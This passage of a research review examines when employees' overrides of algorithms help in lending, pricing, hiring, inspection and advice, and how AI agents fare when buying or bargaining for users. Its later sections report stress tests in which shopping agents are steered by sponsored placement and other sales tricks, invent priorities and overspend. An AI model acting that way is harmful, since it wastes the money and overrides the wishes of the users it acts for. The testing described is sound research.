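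The measures of soft information come mainly from officers' written comments. Research assistants sorted 2,000 of the comments by topic, and a language model trained on their work sorted the rest. For example, one officer noted that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished. The gains are modest. A comment about family support is associated with about ¥460 of extra profit on a ¥100,000 loan. Officers also write comments to justify their decisions, so a long comment may partly reflect the officer's wish to lend more rather than better information.

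Loans to borrowers from the officer's home province did worse, even though the officer might be expected to understand those borrowers better. Loans to referred borrowers did slightly better. This may be because a person who makes a referral risks their own reputation, while a shared home province only gives the officer a reason to be lenient.

Loan officers are supposed to visit customer officers to check that they describe applicants honestly. Visiting remote areas takes longer, so loan officers probably go less often, and loans from these areas did worse. The facts a loan officer hears in a meeting may be only as reliable as the colleague who prepared the application.

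The company encourages competition by showing each officer's approvals on a large screen. Chen and colleagues count officers as under pressure if they have approved fewer loans so far that day than the median officer had by the same time in the previous week. Officers under this pressure added less profit, and they handled 41% of loans.

The largest loss was on borrowers who also had loans elsewhere. Chen and colleagues attribute it to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it is more accurate. The AI should have an advantage on such complicated files, and the officers' screens mark them with a special tag. But a borrower's other loan is not direct evidence of the officer's attitude to the AI. Officers who requested documents the AI had already processed may also have distrusted it, or may just have been careful with a doubtful file. The effect of these requests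 is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the other circumstances.

The evidence on fatigue is also fragile, because the losses in busy hours and around holidays become too small to distinguish from zero if borrowers are assumed to want a fixed amount whatever their limit. Four results hold in all the alternative calculations: the gain from explaining lawsuits and odd cash flows, and the losses in remote areas, with borrowers who have other loans, and when officers lag behind their colleagues. Together, the circumstances in the table explain only about 3% of the variation in officers' contributions, so most of what makes an officer's decision better or worse than the AI's remains unknown.

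### When the lender began to count defaults

Until July 2024, the company had no formal way of evaluating loan officers, and the number of loans they approved mattered most. On 1 July, it began giving equal weight to that number and to the default rate on the loans each officer had approved in the previous 12 months.

Comments about family support and business prospects were then associated with larger gains, and the losses linked to home ties and remote areas shrank. This fits Athey and colleagues' argument that giving an employee the final say works better when the employee's interests are closer to the firm's. An officer who will be held responsible for defaults has more reason to ask whether a borrower's son would really help with repayments.

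Other losses grew, including those on borrowers with other loans and those in busy hours. Officers who were behind on approvals also did worse than before, perhaps because half of their evaluation still depended on volume. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers relied less on the AI once their pay depended on loan quality, and found careful decisions more tiring. An officer who is afraid of defaults may trust their own judgement more, even where the AI's is better.

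The new measure may not have caused all these changes. The company separated its lending department from its sales department at about the same time, and the study had no comparison group of officers whose evaluation stayed the same. The study also leaves out loans that had not fully come due, which probably removes more of the loans made late in the year.

### Did review add judgement or new information?

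The Chinese officers could learn facts that the AI lacked. Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026), in *Second Opinions*, argue that reviewers can also help by interpreting the same facts differently. They used 2007–2020 data from LendingClub, a large American peer-to-peer lending platform where an algorithm assigned each borrower an interest rate. The platform also chose some borrowers at random for verification, which gave a person the chance to review the algorithm's decision.

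Woo and colleagues compared verified and unverified borrowers whose recorded credit profiles were identical. Reviewers gave the verified borrowers higher interest rates, and the increases helped predict default even after accounting for the algorithm's own rate. This could be because the reviewers recognised riskier borrowers or because the higher rates made the loans harder to repay. To separate these explanations, the researchers used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding that changed interest rates for reasons unrelated to individual borrowers. They concluded that the reviewers had mostly recognised risk. They also think some of the increase was caution, since a reviewer may worry more about charging too little than too much.

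The study is good evidence that reviewers' changes helped predict default, but weaker evidence that their judgement was the reason. Verification normally involves checking what borrowers have claimed. Suppose two applicants both report an income of $80,000, and a reviewer discovers that one of them earns $60,000. Their records are identical, but the reviewer now has a fact that the algorithm lacked. Comparing borrowers with identical records cannot rule out this explanation. A better test would be to give reviewers only the data the algorithm used and see whether their changes still predicted default.

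A lender deciding whom to employ would benefit from knowing whether reviewers mainly discover new facts or interpret the same facts better than the model does. The lender could collect new facts routinely and give them to the model, but for better interpretation it needs the reviewers themselves, or a model that can learn from them.

Some human review seems easy to copy. In *Managers versus Machines* (2022), a model was more than 95% accurate at predicting the final credit ratings that bank managers gave to companies. It used the bank's preliminary score, the companies' finances and qualitative factors such as the quality of their management. However, a person presumably had to assess the management first. A model that predicts managers' ratings rather than defaults will also copy the managers' mistakes.

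### When seeing the algorithm's reasons helped

A reviewer may also notice that the algorithm's recommendation doesn't make sense. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people evaluated loan applications together with an algorithm. They had either limited or rich information, and either saw the algorithm's reasons or didn't. The joint decisions were better than those of the people or the algorithm alone, a result called complementarity that experiments on people and AI usually fail to find.

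Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from fairly few cases. Evaluators who could see its reasons chose better cases to override, though they did not override it much more often. The useful overrides tended to come when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict its recommendation. For example, it might recommend refusing the bakery a loan while listing steady sales and low debt among its main reasons. An officer could notice that without knowing anything new about the bakery.

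Overriding the algorithm too often made decisions worse. Suppose an algorithm is wrong on 10 of 100 applications. An evaluator who overrides it eight times might correct six errors and introduce two, leaving six in total. Another who overrides it 30 times might correct eight errors but introduce 22, leaving 24.

The collaboration mainly reduced wrongful refusals, without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who later defaulted. This benefits both applicants and the lender, whereas a reviewer who only adds caution protects the lender but harms applicants.

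*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a similar result from a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made better decisions and showed less gender bias when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. Lu and Zhang also worked on the disagreement experiment, so the two papers are not fully independent. In the first review by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations made no significant difference on average. But they may help more in lending, where an evaluator with a detailed file can check the reasons against it.

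### Giving suppliers more discretion

Unlike the studies discussed so far, *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) varies how much freedom people have to depart from a recommendation. It reports an experiment on trade credit, which a supplier gives by delivering goods before the customer pays. The 428 suppliers in the experiment subscribed to Credit2B, a service that scores customers with a neural network and recommends a credit limit for each. Together, the suppliers dealt with nearly 500,000 customers.

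At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave about half of the suppliers, chosen at random, a slider for raising or lowering each recommended limit. They were told by email to use it if they had their own information about a customer. The other suppliers saw no change. Over the next three months, the difference between the recommended limits and the credit actually given grew by 18% more among suppliers with the slider than among the others.

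These suppliers moved credit towards customers with lower scores, making many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, without lending more in total. More than half of their credit had previously gone to the safest group. Even so, the customers they gave credit to later had better payment records and credit scores than those of the other suppliers. *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021), a commentary on the research, describes the main results as larger falls in late payment and bigger sales orders.

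Credit risk improved only among private companies with no public accounts and no social media presence. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts. The model may already have had enough data on those customers.

Where suppliers competed for the same customers, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but received larger increases in future orders. This may be a reasonable tradeoff, because a supplier also profits from the sale and may accept some late payments to win it. The model predicted only whether customers would pay on time, so judging the suppliers by late payments alone would make their decisions look worse than they were.

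The experiment gives good evidence of cause and effect because it assigned the slider at random, but it did not compare suppliers who had discretion with suppliers who had none. *Technology is changing lending* notes that the suppliers without the slider could also depart from the recommendations, though they had no slider as a reminder. Before the experiment, the credit that suppliers actually extended already differed considerably from the recommended limits. The results therefore show what happens when a firm makes departures easier and encourages them. The experiment also lasted only a few months, and Costello served on Credit2B's advisory board.

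### Car loans and the case for the machine

Two other studies compared people with a machine instead of having people review the machine's advice. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams ran a randomised experiment on car loans that covered 2 million applications in 40 states, according to CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences*. Machine underwriters outperformed human ones. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the human underwriters had an incentive to charge too little to win business and were worse at handling data in complex cases.

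Liu's earlier research used more than 30,000 loans that a Chinese small-business lender made between 2011 and 2015. A machine-learning model outperformed the loan officers, even though they could phone people to collect soft information. The officers used fewer of the recorded facts than the model did, combined them in simpler ways and gave too much weight to the most noticeable ones.

These results support using a machine instead of an unaided officer, but they do not show that a lender should stop officers from reviewing the machine's advice. An officer who is worse overall may still know which of the machine's recommendations are wrong.

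### Where the studies agree and conflict

The clearest finding across the studies is that officers need a specific reason to depart from the model, such as an explanation for odd cash flow, knowledge of a customer who has left few public records, or a contradiction in the model's reasoning. General confidence in their own experience is not enough. In these studies, commercial pressure also changed how people used their discretion. Officers at the Chinese lender added less profit when they were behind on approvals, car-loan underwriters underpriced loans to win business, and suppliers took on riskier customers when they had to compete for them.

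The studies seem to disagree about difficult cases, probably because the cases are difficult in different ways. People did worse on complex loans at the Chinese lender and in the car-loan experiment, but they improved on the model for little-known trade customers. A borrower with five other loans has a long record, which a machine can process better than a person can. A small private supplier with no public accounts has hardly any record, so a phone call may reveal more than the data. A lender that sends officers every "difficult" case would therefore give them both the cases where they help most and the cases where they help least.

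The studies conflict more deeply over whether it helps for people to think differently from the model. Woo and colleagues attribute the LendingClub reviewers' success to processing the same information differently. Wang and colleagues find that differences in how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement, but not to better joint decisions. The two results would be compatible if the LendingClub reviewers were actually discovering new facts.

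The value of soft information may also change. Chen and colleagues used a language model to sort officers' comments, which suggests that a lender that records such comments can give them to its AI. Officers would then have less to add. In *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, Cong finds that loan applications convey less soft information when borrowers write them with ChatGPT, probably because the texts become more alike. Lenders then make worse decisions unless they rely more on hard data. This may make a conversation with the applicant more valuable than a written statement.

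Finally, the studies differ on which way people should adjust the model's advice. Officers at the Chinese lender lent more at lower rates, while reviewers at LendingClub charged higher rates. Both groups look successful partly because of how researchers measured success. The profit calculation at the Chinese lender favors larger loans, and the LendingClub analysis counts rate increases as successful if they predict default, even if they also drive good borrowers away. To find out whether its own officers improve on the model, a lender would need to compare both sets of decisions on the same measure of profit and include the applicants it refused.

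## What happens when employees can overrule the AI in pricing, hiring, inspection and investment advice?

A retailer can test overrides more easily than a lender can. It can ignore employees' changes in a random half of its shops or products and compare profits a few weeks or months later. Several companies have run experiments like this, and others have let researchers study their records. The table shows how six arrangements divided the decision between employees and the AI.

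| Setting | What the AI produced | What people could do | How often they departed from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car parts, shelves | A list of products to remove from shops | Buyers could keep a product | More than half of proposed removals |
| Car parts, forecasts | Demand forecasts for a stock algorithm | Buyers could change the forecasts | About 80% of established products |
| Zalando, online fashion | Prices that took effect by default | Category managers could lower them | About 7% of prices |
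| Zara, clearance sales | Weekly price recommendations | Country managers set the prices | 39% of prices in Zara's own shops, 54% in franchises |
| Nine hotels | Room price recommendations | Hotel managers set the prices | Rarely changed prices, but usually copied the AI's price when they did |
| German savings bank | Risk ratings for investments | Bankers wrote the advice | 30% of recommendations |

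### Which products to keep on the shelf

Buyers at an American car-parts retailer decide what its shops stock. A car has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and drivers will go elsewhere if a shop doesn't have the one they need. The company built an AI tool that flagged underperforming products for removal, but buyers rejected more than half of its proposals. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested whether the buyers were right. For 12 months, the company followed the buyers' overrides in randomly chosen shops and ignored them in others. The overrides reduced profit by 5.77%.

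Overrides raised profit on new parts by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), but the average is lower because they lost money on older parts, which were the great majority. A new part has no sales history for an AI to learn from, but buyers can ask the manufacturer about it. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts from a dealer, who orders them from the manufacturer, so the manufacturer learns which parts fail before the retailer does. Buyers told the researchers that they often discuss this with suppliers. This is a plausible explanation for the gain on new parts, although the experiment did not vary what buyers knew.

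Suppose new products bring in 5% of the retailer's profit. A 23% gain on them adds about 1% to the total, so overrides on older products must have cost about 7%. The retailer could keep the gain and avoid the loss by allowing overrides only on new products.

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), had the opposite overall result. Buyers could change the demand forecast for a product, which an algorithm then used to manage stock. This raised profit by 4.92% compared with leaving the forecasts alone. A buyer who hears that a part often fails can raise its forecast without working out which shops should carry it. Neither experiment compared correcting an algorithm's input with correcting its output on the same decisions, so together they don't establish that people should correct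 only the input.

In their web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues rank products by the previous year's gross margin and find that the top tenth accounted for about two-thirds of the benefit from buyers' adjustments, and the top fifth for 97%. Adjustments reduced profit on some of the less valuable products. Yet among established products, buyers changed the forecasts for 79% of the less valuable half and 82% of the more valuable half. The company might have kept most of the gain and saved much of the work by asking buyers to review only the top fifth of its products.

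The appendix also tests whether buyers knew something that the algorithm didn't. Changing forecasts at random makes them worse, because each change adds an error of its own. Changes reduce the spread of errors only if they tend to go up where the algorithm was too low and down where it was too high, by enough to outweigh the error they add. In statistical terms:

change in variance of errors = variance of adjustments + 2 × covariance of adjustments with the algorithm's errors

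For these buyers, the result was 2,361 − 2 × 2,065, or about −1,769, so their adjustments removed more error than they added. They may have had outside information, or they may have interpreted the same sales figures better than the algorithm did. The LendingClub study left the same question open.

Evidence from other companies is less encouraging. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. People's adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, whereas lowering it usually helped, especially if the reduction was large. This may be because managers who hope for strong sales or fear running out of stock raise forecasts without evidence of higher demand.

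### Which price changes to block

At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, an AI algorithm sets each product's discount in each country, usually once a week. The resulting price takes effect unless category managers, who each follow trends in one part of the range, lower it further. The products whose prices they changed brought in about 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested category managers' changes to the algorithm's prices by blocking some of them at random, without telling the managers. The first experiment included only the half of the changes that looked worst when the company compared its forecast profit margins at the manager's price and the algorithm's price. Blocking these changes for 15 days raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but increased profit by 237%. The percentage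 increase in profit is probably so large because these products earned little at the managers' prices, and some groups of them lost money.

In the second experiment, Zalando blocked every change to a random selection of products for 13 days. Among products that managers had wanted to change, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly. The average again combined different effects. Blocking the changes that the same forecasts ranked in the better half reduced profit, while blocking the rest seemed to raise it, though that increase could be due to chance. A company may therefore do better by screening overrides than by allowing or forbidding them all.

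One clear cause of the bad overrides seems to be that category managers set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm sets a separate one for each. A 40% discount on a winter coat might make sense in Spain in February but waste money in Sweden, where people would still pay more.

The good overrides are harder to explain. Category managers may spot trends that don't yet appear in the data. But the company's forecasts could distinguish the better changes from the worse ones, so some of the relevant information was already in its systems. Huelden and colleagues suggest that safety limits are part of the explanation, because managers can change a price by more in one week than the algorithm is allowed to. In some cases, an override may help more because the manager is allowed to make a large change than because the manager has special knowledge of fashion.

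The experiments measured profit over only two weeks, and blocking price cuts left more clothes unsold. If Zalando later had to sell them at bigger discounts, the results may overstate the benefit of blocking. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

### Old habits and missing costs

Zara's clearance system recommends the price cuts that it expects to bring in the most revenue. In a 2008 trial in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara expected its country managers to follow the system but gave them the final say, and their bonuses depended on revenue. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that the managers often overrode it. In the winter sale of 2010, the median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, but the median decision was to cut it by about 20%.

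Before Zara had the system, managers usually cut a price when the remaining stock looked likely to outlast the sale. That rule clears the shelves but can reduce revenue. Suppose a shop has 100 shirts left and could sell 60 at €20 or all 100 at €10. It would take in €1,200 at the higher price and €1,000 at the lower one, even if it threw away the 40 unsold shirts.

Managers departed from the recommendation more often, and by larger amounts, when stock was selling slowly. In countries where Zara owned the shops, they also departed from it more often when they had more prices to set. They tended to merge price groups, as they had before, which left them with fewer decisions. Franchise managers, however, followed the system slightly more often when they had more prices to set.

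Bonuses tied to revenue should not have encouraged these choices, so habit is a more likely explanation than self-interest. The study doesn't measure how much each override cost, and some were probably right. But if managers had acted mainly on local knowledge, their overrides would probably have matched the old rule less closely.

Zara tried to get managers to overrule the system less often by changing what they saw on their screens. It first added a measure of revenue, which had no clear effect. A year later, it showed each manager's result beside the previous year's. Franchise managers then followed the system about 9.5 percentage points more often, relative to managers in countries where Zara owned the shops. The increase was largest among those who had followed it least. Zara made the change everywhere at once, so other events may have contributed.

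An override can also reveal a cost that the system leaves out. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* examined five supermarkets whose managers regularly changed automated orders. A manager might, for example, order early so that a delivery arrives on a quiet day, when staff have time to fill the shelves. A system that counts only the cost of holding stock would treat this as a mistake, but staff time is also a cost, and the company should add it to the system. If managers order too much because head office criticises them only for empty shelves, the company should instead change how it judges them.

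### When managers rarely use the final say

Hotel managers seem to lose money mainly by leaving prices unchanged. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studied nine hotels that received price recommendations from an outside company. Managers changed the price of a given room and date about once a month, while the recommended price changed about four times as often. When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation 84% of the time.

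Managers need time to review a price, while an algorithm needs almost none, so the company that supplies the recommendations has a reason to exaggerate price changes. If the best price rises by €10, recommending a rise of €12 makes a busy manager more likely to act. Garcia and colleagues estimate that recommendations exaggerate changes by about 20% overall, and by 5% to 50% at individual hotels. A manager who copies an exaggerated recommendation sets the wrong price, while one who expects exaggeration may change the price too little.

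The researchers estimate that the managers' decisions reduced losses from wrong prices by only 1–2% compared with never changing prices. Letting the algorithm set prices would reduce those losses by 4–36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the extra gain would come from changing prices more often. These figures come from a model fitted to the hotels' data, not from an experiment with full automation.

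In the model by Athey and colleagues, having the final say gives people a reason to investigate. The hotel managers had the final say but rarely investigated, even though, according to the estimates, they could have obtained very precise information. A hotel could still use its managers' knowledge by letting the AI's price take effect unless they object. Some pricing companies already change prices automatically within an agreed range and ask for approval only for changes outside it.

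Managers who intervene need to see the likely effects of their changes. *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* (2026) describes a tool that lets planners change one price and see the predicted effect on sales and margins across the whole range. They can use it to account for a rival's recent move or a relationship with a retailer. The paper credits this feature with building trust in the system, but that trust isn't evidence that planners' changes raise profit.

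### Hiring

Shops see the effect of a price within days, while employers may need months to find out whether they hired well. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced job tests for low-skilled service work. Managers saw applicants' test results but could hire a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more of these exceptions made worse hires on average, judged by how long the workers stayed. Unlike the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment, these managers could have had private information about candidates, yet their exceptions still seemed to do more harm than good overall. Since the study compares managers, it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake.

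More recent hiring systems conduct interviews themselves. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues ran a randomised trial with about 37,000 applicants for junior software developer jobs. Applicants went through either a structured video interview with an AI or ordinary résumé screening, and people conducted the final interview in both routes. Among candidates who reached the final interview, 54% of those from the AI route passed, compared with 34% of those from résumé screening.

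Because applicants were randomly assigned to a route, the difference is good evidence that the AI interview selected candidates whom human interviewers preferred. It doesn't show that those candidates would do the job better, because the final interview may partly reward interview skill, which the AI route had already selected for.

We also learn little from a pass rate about the applicants who never reached the final interview. Suppose each route starts with 1,000 people. The AI route sends 100 to the final interview and 54 pass, while the résumé route sends 200 and 68 pass. The AI route has the higher pass rate (54% versus 34%) but finds 14 fewer acceptable candidates. It may still be the better choice if interviewers' time is expensive.

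Five months later, 23% of applicants from the AI route had new jobs, compared with 18% from the usual route. This is a useful second check if other employers hired them without knowing how they had done in the AI interview, but it doesn't measure how well they did their new jobs. The AI also tended to select younger applicants with fewer credentials. That could help people whom a résumé screen would miss, but it could put older applicants at a disadvantage.

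The trial compared two ways of choosing whom to interview, so it does not show whether the human interviewers improved on the AI's choices. To find out, an employer could hire a random selection of the candidates whom the AI recommended but the interviewers rejected, and measure their work. This would not reveal good applicants whom the AI had screened out, and interviewers who meet only the people on the AI's shortlist cannot overrule those rejections.

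### Inspections with more than one aim

Overrides are harder to judge when an organisation has several aims. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) studied a pilot at a public inspections department. Algorithms predicted where inspectors would find violations considerably better than the usual method did. But inspectors could still choose where to go and often overrode the recommendations, and the better predictions did not lead to better decisions.

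The inspectors' defenders could reply that finding violations was only part of the job. Suppose an algorithm ranks a restaurant across town first, but an inspector instead visits three nearby restaurants, one of which is overdue for a legally required visit. The inspector may find fewer violations but has covered more businesses and met a legal duty. Researchers who count only violations would record this sensible choice as a failure.

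Kim and colleagues found that inspectors overrode the algorithms partly to serve the department's other aims, but that doing so did not improve outcomes. This weakens the defence of overrides, although they may have had benefits that nobody measured. The department could decide in advance how much each aim matters and add travel time and overdue visits to the ranking, as a supermarket could add the cost of filling shelves. Inspectors would then need a reason specific to the business, such as a recent complaint, to depart from the list.

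### Investment advice and customers' trust

An adviser's override of the AI affects results only if the customer follows the advice. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied both the overrides and the customers' responses at a large German savings bank that was considering a new product, investments in personal loans.

In the first step, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then with the AI's risk rating. They had the same seven facts about each loan as the AI and earned money for correct recommendations. The AI had been right about 73% of the time in earlier tests. After seeing its rating, the bankers moved closer to it, but their investment recommendations still differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. Their final recommendations were about three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.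 The study gives no sign that the bankers improved the advice, and it is too small to rule out that they made it modestly worse.

In the second step, 130 of the bank's customers made real investment decisions on ten loans, before and after receiving advice. The bank randomly told them that the advice came from an AI, from a banker working with an AI, or from a banker. The two banker groups received identical advice, which was the most common answer among the bankers who had used the AI. Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the banker with the AI than the AI alone. On the four loans where these two sources gave the same advice, customers followed the banker with the AI 79% of the time and the AI alone 68% of the time.

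Yang and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that customers followed the advice because they thought a banker and an AI together would be more accurate. Customers followed it about as often when the bank attributed it to a banker alone, so the combination did not seem to be what attracted them. The banker's involvement also made the clearest difference on riskier loans, where people may be more anxious and want reassurance.

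The researchers then ran an online experiment with 87 usable participants. This time everyone received the same advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. People still followed it about seven percentage points more often when a banker was involved. Before learning the accuracy, they had expected a banker alone to be right less than 70% of the time, so they did not seem to think bankers were especially good at this task. Among people unsure of their own decisions, a banker's involvement was linked to greater emotional trust, or comfort in relying on the adviser, but not clearly to greater confidence in the adviser's competence.

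This is reasonable evidence that customers were not responding to better advice, but weaker evidence that emotional trust was the main cause. Participants answered the questions about trust after making their decisions, so following the advice may have affected how they felt about the adviser. Accounting for emotional trust also only reduced the banker's effect from 7.1 to 5.9 percentage points, leaving most of it unexplained, perhaps partly because a few survey questions can measure trust only imperfectly.

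Customers at the bank benefited from following the advice more often. Yang and colleagues estimate that final payoffs were about 45% higher with a banker involved. Their calculation uses logarithms, which give extra weight to avoiding very low payoffs, so average payoffs were not necessarily 45% higher.

The same response would make bad advice more harmful. Suppose a banker's involvement raises the share of customers who follow a recommendation from 68% to 79%, whether or not the recommendation is right. If the advice is right 70% of the time, the share of correct decisions rises from 57% to 62%. If it is right only 40% of the time, the share falls from 46% to 44%. Yang and colleagues warn of this risk and recommend that firms keep monitoring the quality of the advice. A bank that cares mainly about sales might otherwise add a banker who reassures customers but has no time to check the AI's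 recommendations.

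## What changes when an AI agent buys or bargains on a person's behalf?

The savings bank's customers still decided for themselves whether to invest. When a user delegates a purchase to an AI agent, the agent makes that decision, and the user may learn of it only after the money has gone. A bad recommendation does no harm if the user ignores it, but an order or an accepted offer is a commitment. In procurement, as *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out, a delegated agent's offers and acceptances directly set the terms of the contract. Firms can use such agents to bargain with suppliers too small to be worth a human buyer's time, so both the gains and any systematic mistakes repeat across many contracts.

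Consumers seem more willing to let an AI shop for them than pay for them. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an AI complete a purchase alone.

### The same AI as adviser, coach and delegate

Zhu and colleagues used a chip-trading game to test what happens when people can give up approval. In it, 243 people played in 81 groups of three, and each player knew only their own chip values. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, chance decided which of them got the trade.

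Every group played three games in random order, each with a different form of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an adviser, the AI suggested moves, and as a coach, it commented on the player's own moves. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but not change or stop the move. Players could choose not to use the AI on any turn, and they could not see whether others were using it. The researchers compared the results with those of 72 groups that had played without AI in an earlier experiment.

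| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Change in the group's gains, in points of the maximum possible | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
| Joint gain per accepted offer made with the AI | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Joint gain per accepted offer made without it | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

Groups without AI captured about 54% of the possible gains from trade, and access to the delegate raised this to about 62%. The other two forms of help made no significant difference. The delegate's effect was no longer significant after correcting for testing three forms of help (p = 0.033 before, 0.10 after), so the result is only suggestive.

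The delegate also seemed to help people who didn't use it. In the delegate games, players who made all their own proposals gained 21.6% more than players in the earlier groups, perhaps because other players' delegates made them better offers. This result is weaker still (p = 0.054 before correction, 0.16 after). Those players chose to do without the AI, so they may have been better at bargaining. Unassisted players in the adviser games showed no such benefit, even though players there accepted about as many AI-assisted offers, which counts against good AI offers as the cause.

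Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to a "human filter". Players who asked the adviser for a proposal edited it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. After hearing from the coach, only 30% changed their own proposal. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their first answer 96% of the time, even if the coach disagreed.

The table only partly supports this explanation. Accepted offers made with the adviser, including edited ones, were worth nearly as much as the delegate's (3.20 against 3.29). The larger gap is between the offers people made without any AI in the two kinds of game (2.68 against 3.11), which editing can't directly explain. People may have weakened some good proposals, but most of the delegate's apparent advantage comes from something else, which the experiment doesn't identify.

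The game also suited the AI. It had the exact value of every chip to its user, and in simulations it already bargained better than people did. It took about ten seconds of a 60-second turn to answer, which left players less time to consider the adviser's suggestion but didn't matter to those who delegated. Cautious, even-handed offers may also be more useful outside the game. The players would never meet again, but a baker who buys flour from the same mill every week has a reason to leave the miller satisfied.

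### When agents don't know what the user wants

Real shoppers rarely state a value for everything they might buy, so an agent has to infer what they want from instructions, past behaviour and personal details. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) describes these as proxies for preferences the agent never observes. Such proxies can mislead the agent. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes a test on 31,865 real online shopping sessions in which the best language model given only a prompt correctly predicted 11.86% of shoppers' next actions. The models also tended to buy more than the shoppers had.

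Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how, in December 2025, Claude models traded belongings for 69 Anthropic employees who had volunteered. The models interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes, then bought and sold for them without asking for approval. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In the market whose deals the company honoured, agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

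In two of four parallel markets, Anthropic randomly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying, large differences given a median price of $12. Yet people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model made them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Asking these users to approve each deal would probably not have helped much, because someone who sees only a $38 offer for a broken bicycle can't tell that a better agent would have got $65. The volunteers were colleagues trading small items, so the experiment shows little about how agents cope with sellers who try to exploit them.

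*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested AI shopping agents in nine simulated marketplaces. In each of 52 tasks, one product was best on every criterion the user had given. Agents from five model families bought that product 78.6% of the time when the site was neutral, but only 17.3% of the time when the site used eight common sales techniques, such as sponsored placement and fees that appear late. The prices and products were identical in both versions. The best performer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with little time to reason, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

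More reasoning helped in ordinary shops but not in a very large one. With 2,112 products to search, GPT-5.6 Sol on a high reasoning setting found the best product 90% of the time on the neutral site. On the other site, it never found the best product in 50 attempts, because it stopped each time on the first of 88 pages of results. Agents also invented priorities when a request gave equal weight to a laptop's lightness and its battery life. Of the laptops they had looked at, they usually bought the one that was best on the quality mentioned first.

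These figures come from a stress test and don't estimate how often agents fail in real shops. All eight techniques operated at once, the site never promoted the best product, and a close second counted as a failure. The experiment also had no human shoppers, who might have fared badly too. But sponsored placement alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success in the general shop from 100% to 63%. An earlier experiment with leading models, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), found that a "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to choose a product, while a good position on the page could make them more likely to. Agents may therefore discount an advertisement they recognise and still favour whatever appears near the top. In the same experiment, small changes to a product's title or an update to the model could also shift sales.

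Li and colleagues fixed much of the problem by making the agent write down the user's requirements before browsing and giving it a tool to check, before paying, whether it had searched enough. Its success rate in the largest shop rose from 0% to 80%. Putting similar advice in the agent's instructions raised it to only 13%.

### Four limits on one purchase

Suppose a user asks an agent to replace a broken washing machine for no more than £500, and the agent finds a suitable one for £430. The user can limit what the agent does next in several ways, and can combine them.

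**A spending limit** stops the agent from paying more than a set amount, such as £500. The sixteen models that Shimizu and colleagues tested almost always followed a limit stated in their instructions, buying in only 0.4% of cases when the price was 20% above it. Below the limit, price hardly affected their decisions. With neutral or permissive instructions, they bought otherwise suitable items more than 90% of the time whether the price was 12% or 90% of the limit.

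A generous spending limit can raise the price a user pays. In simulated negotiations, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyer agents with larger budgets tended to accept the first offer below the budget instead of bargaining. An agent told it may spend £500 might therefore pay £490 for a machine it could have had for £400. The user could give the agent a lower target price and let the payment system enforce the £500 limit. The system should also limit total spending, since ten purchases of £490 would each fall within the £500 limit.

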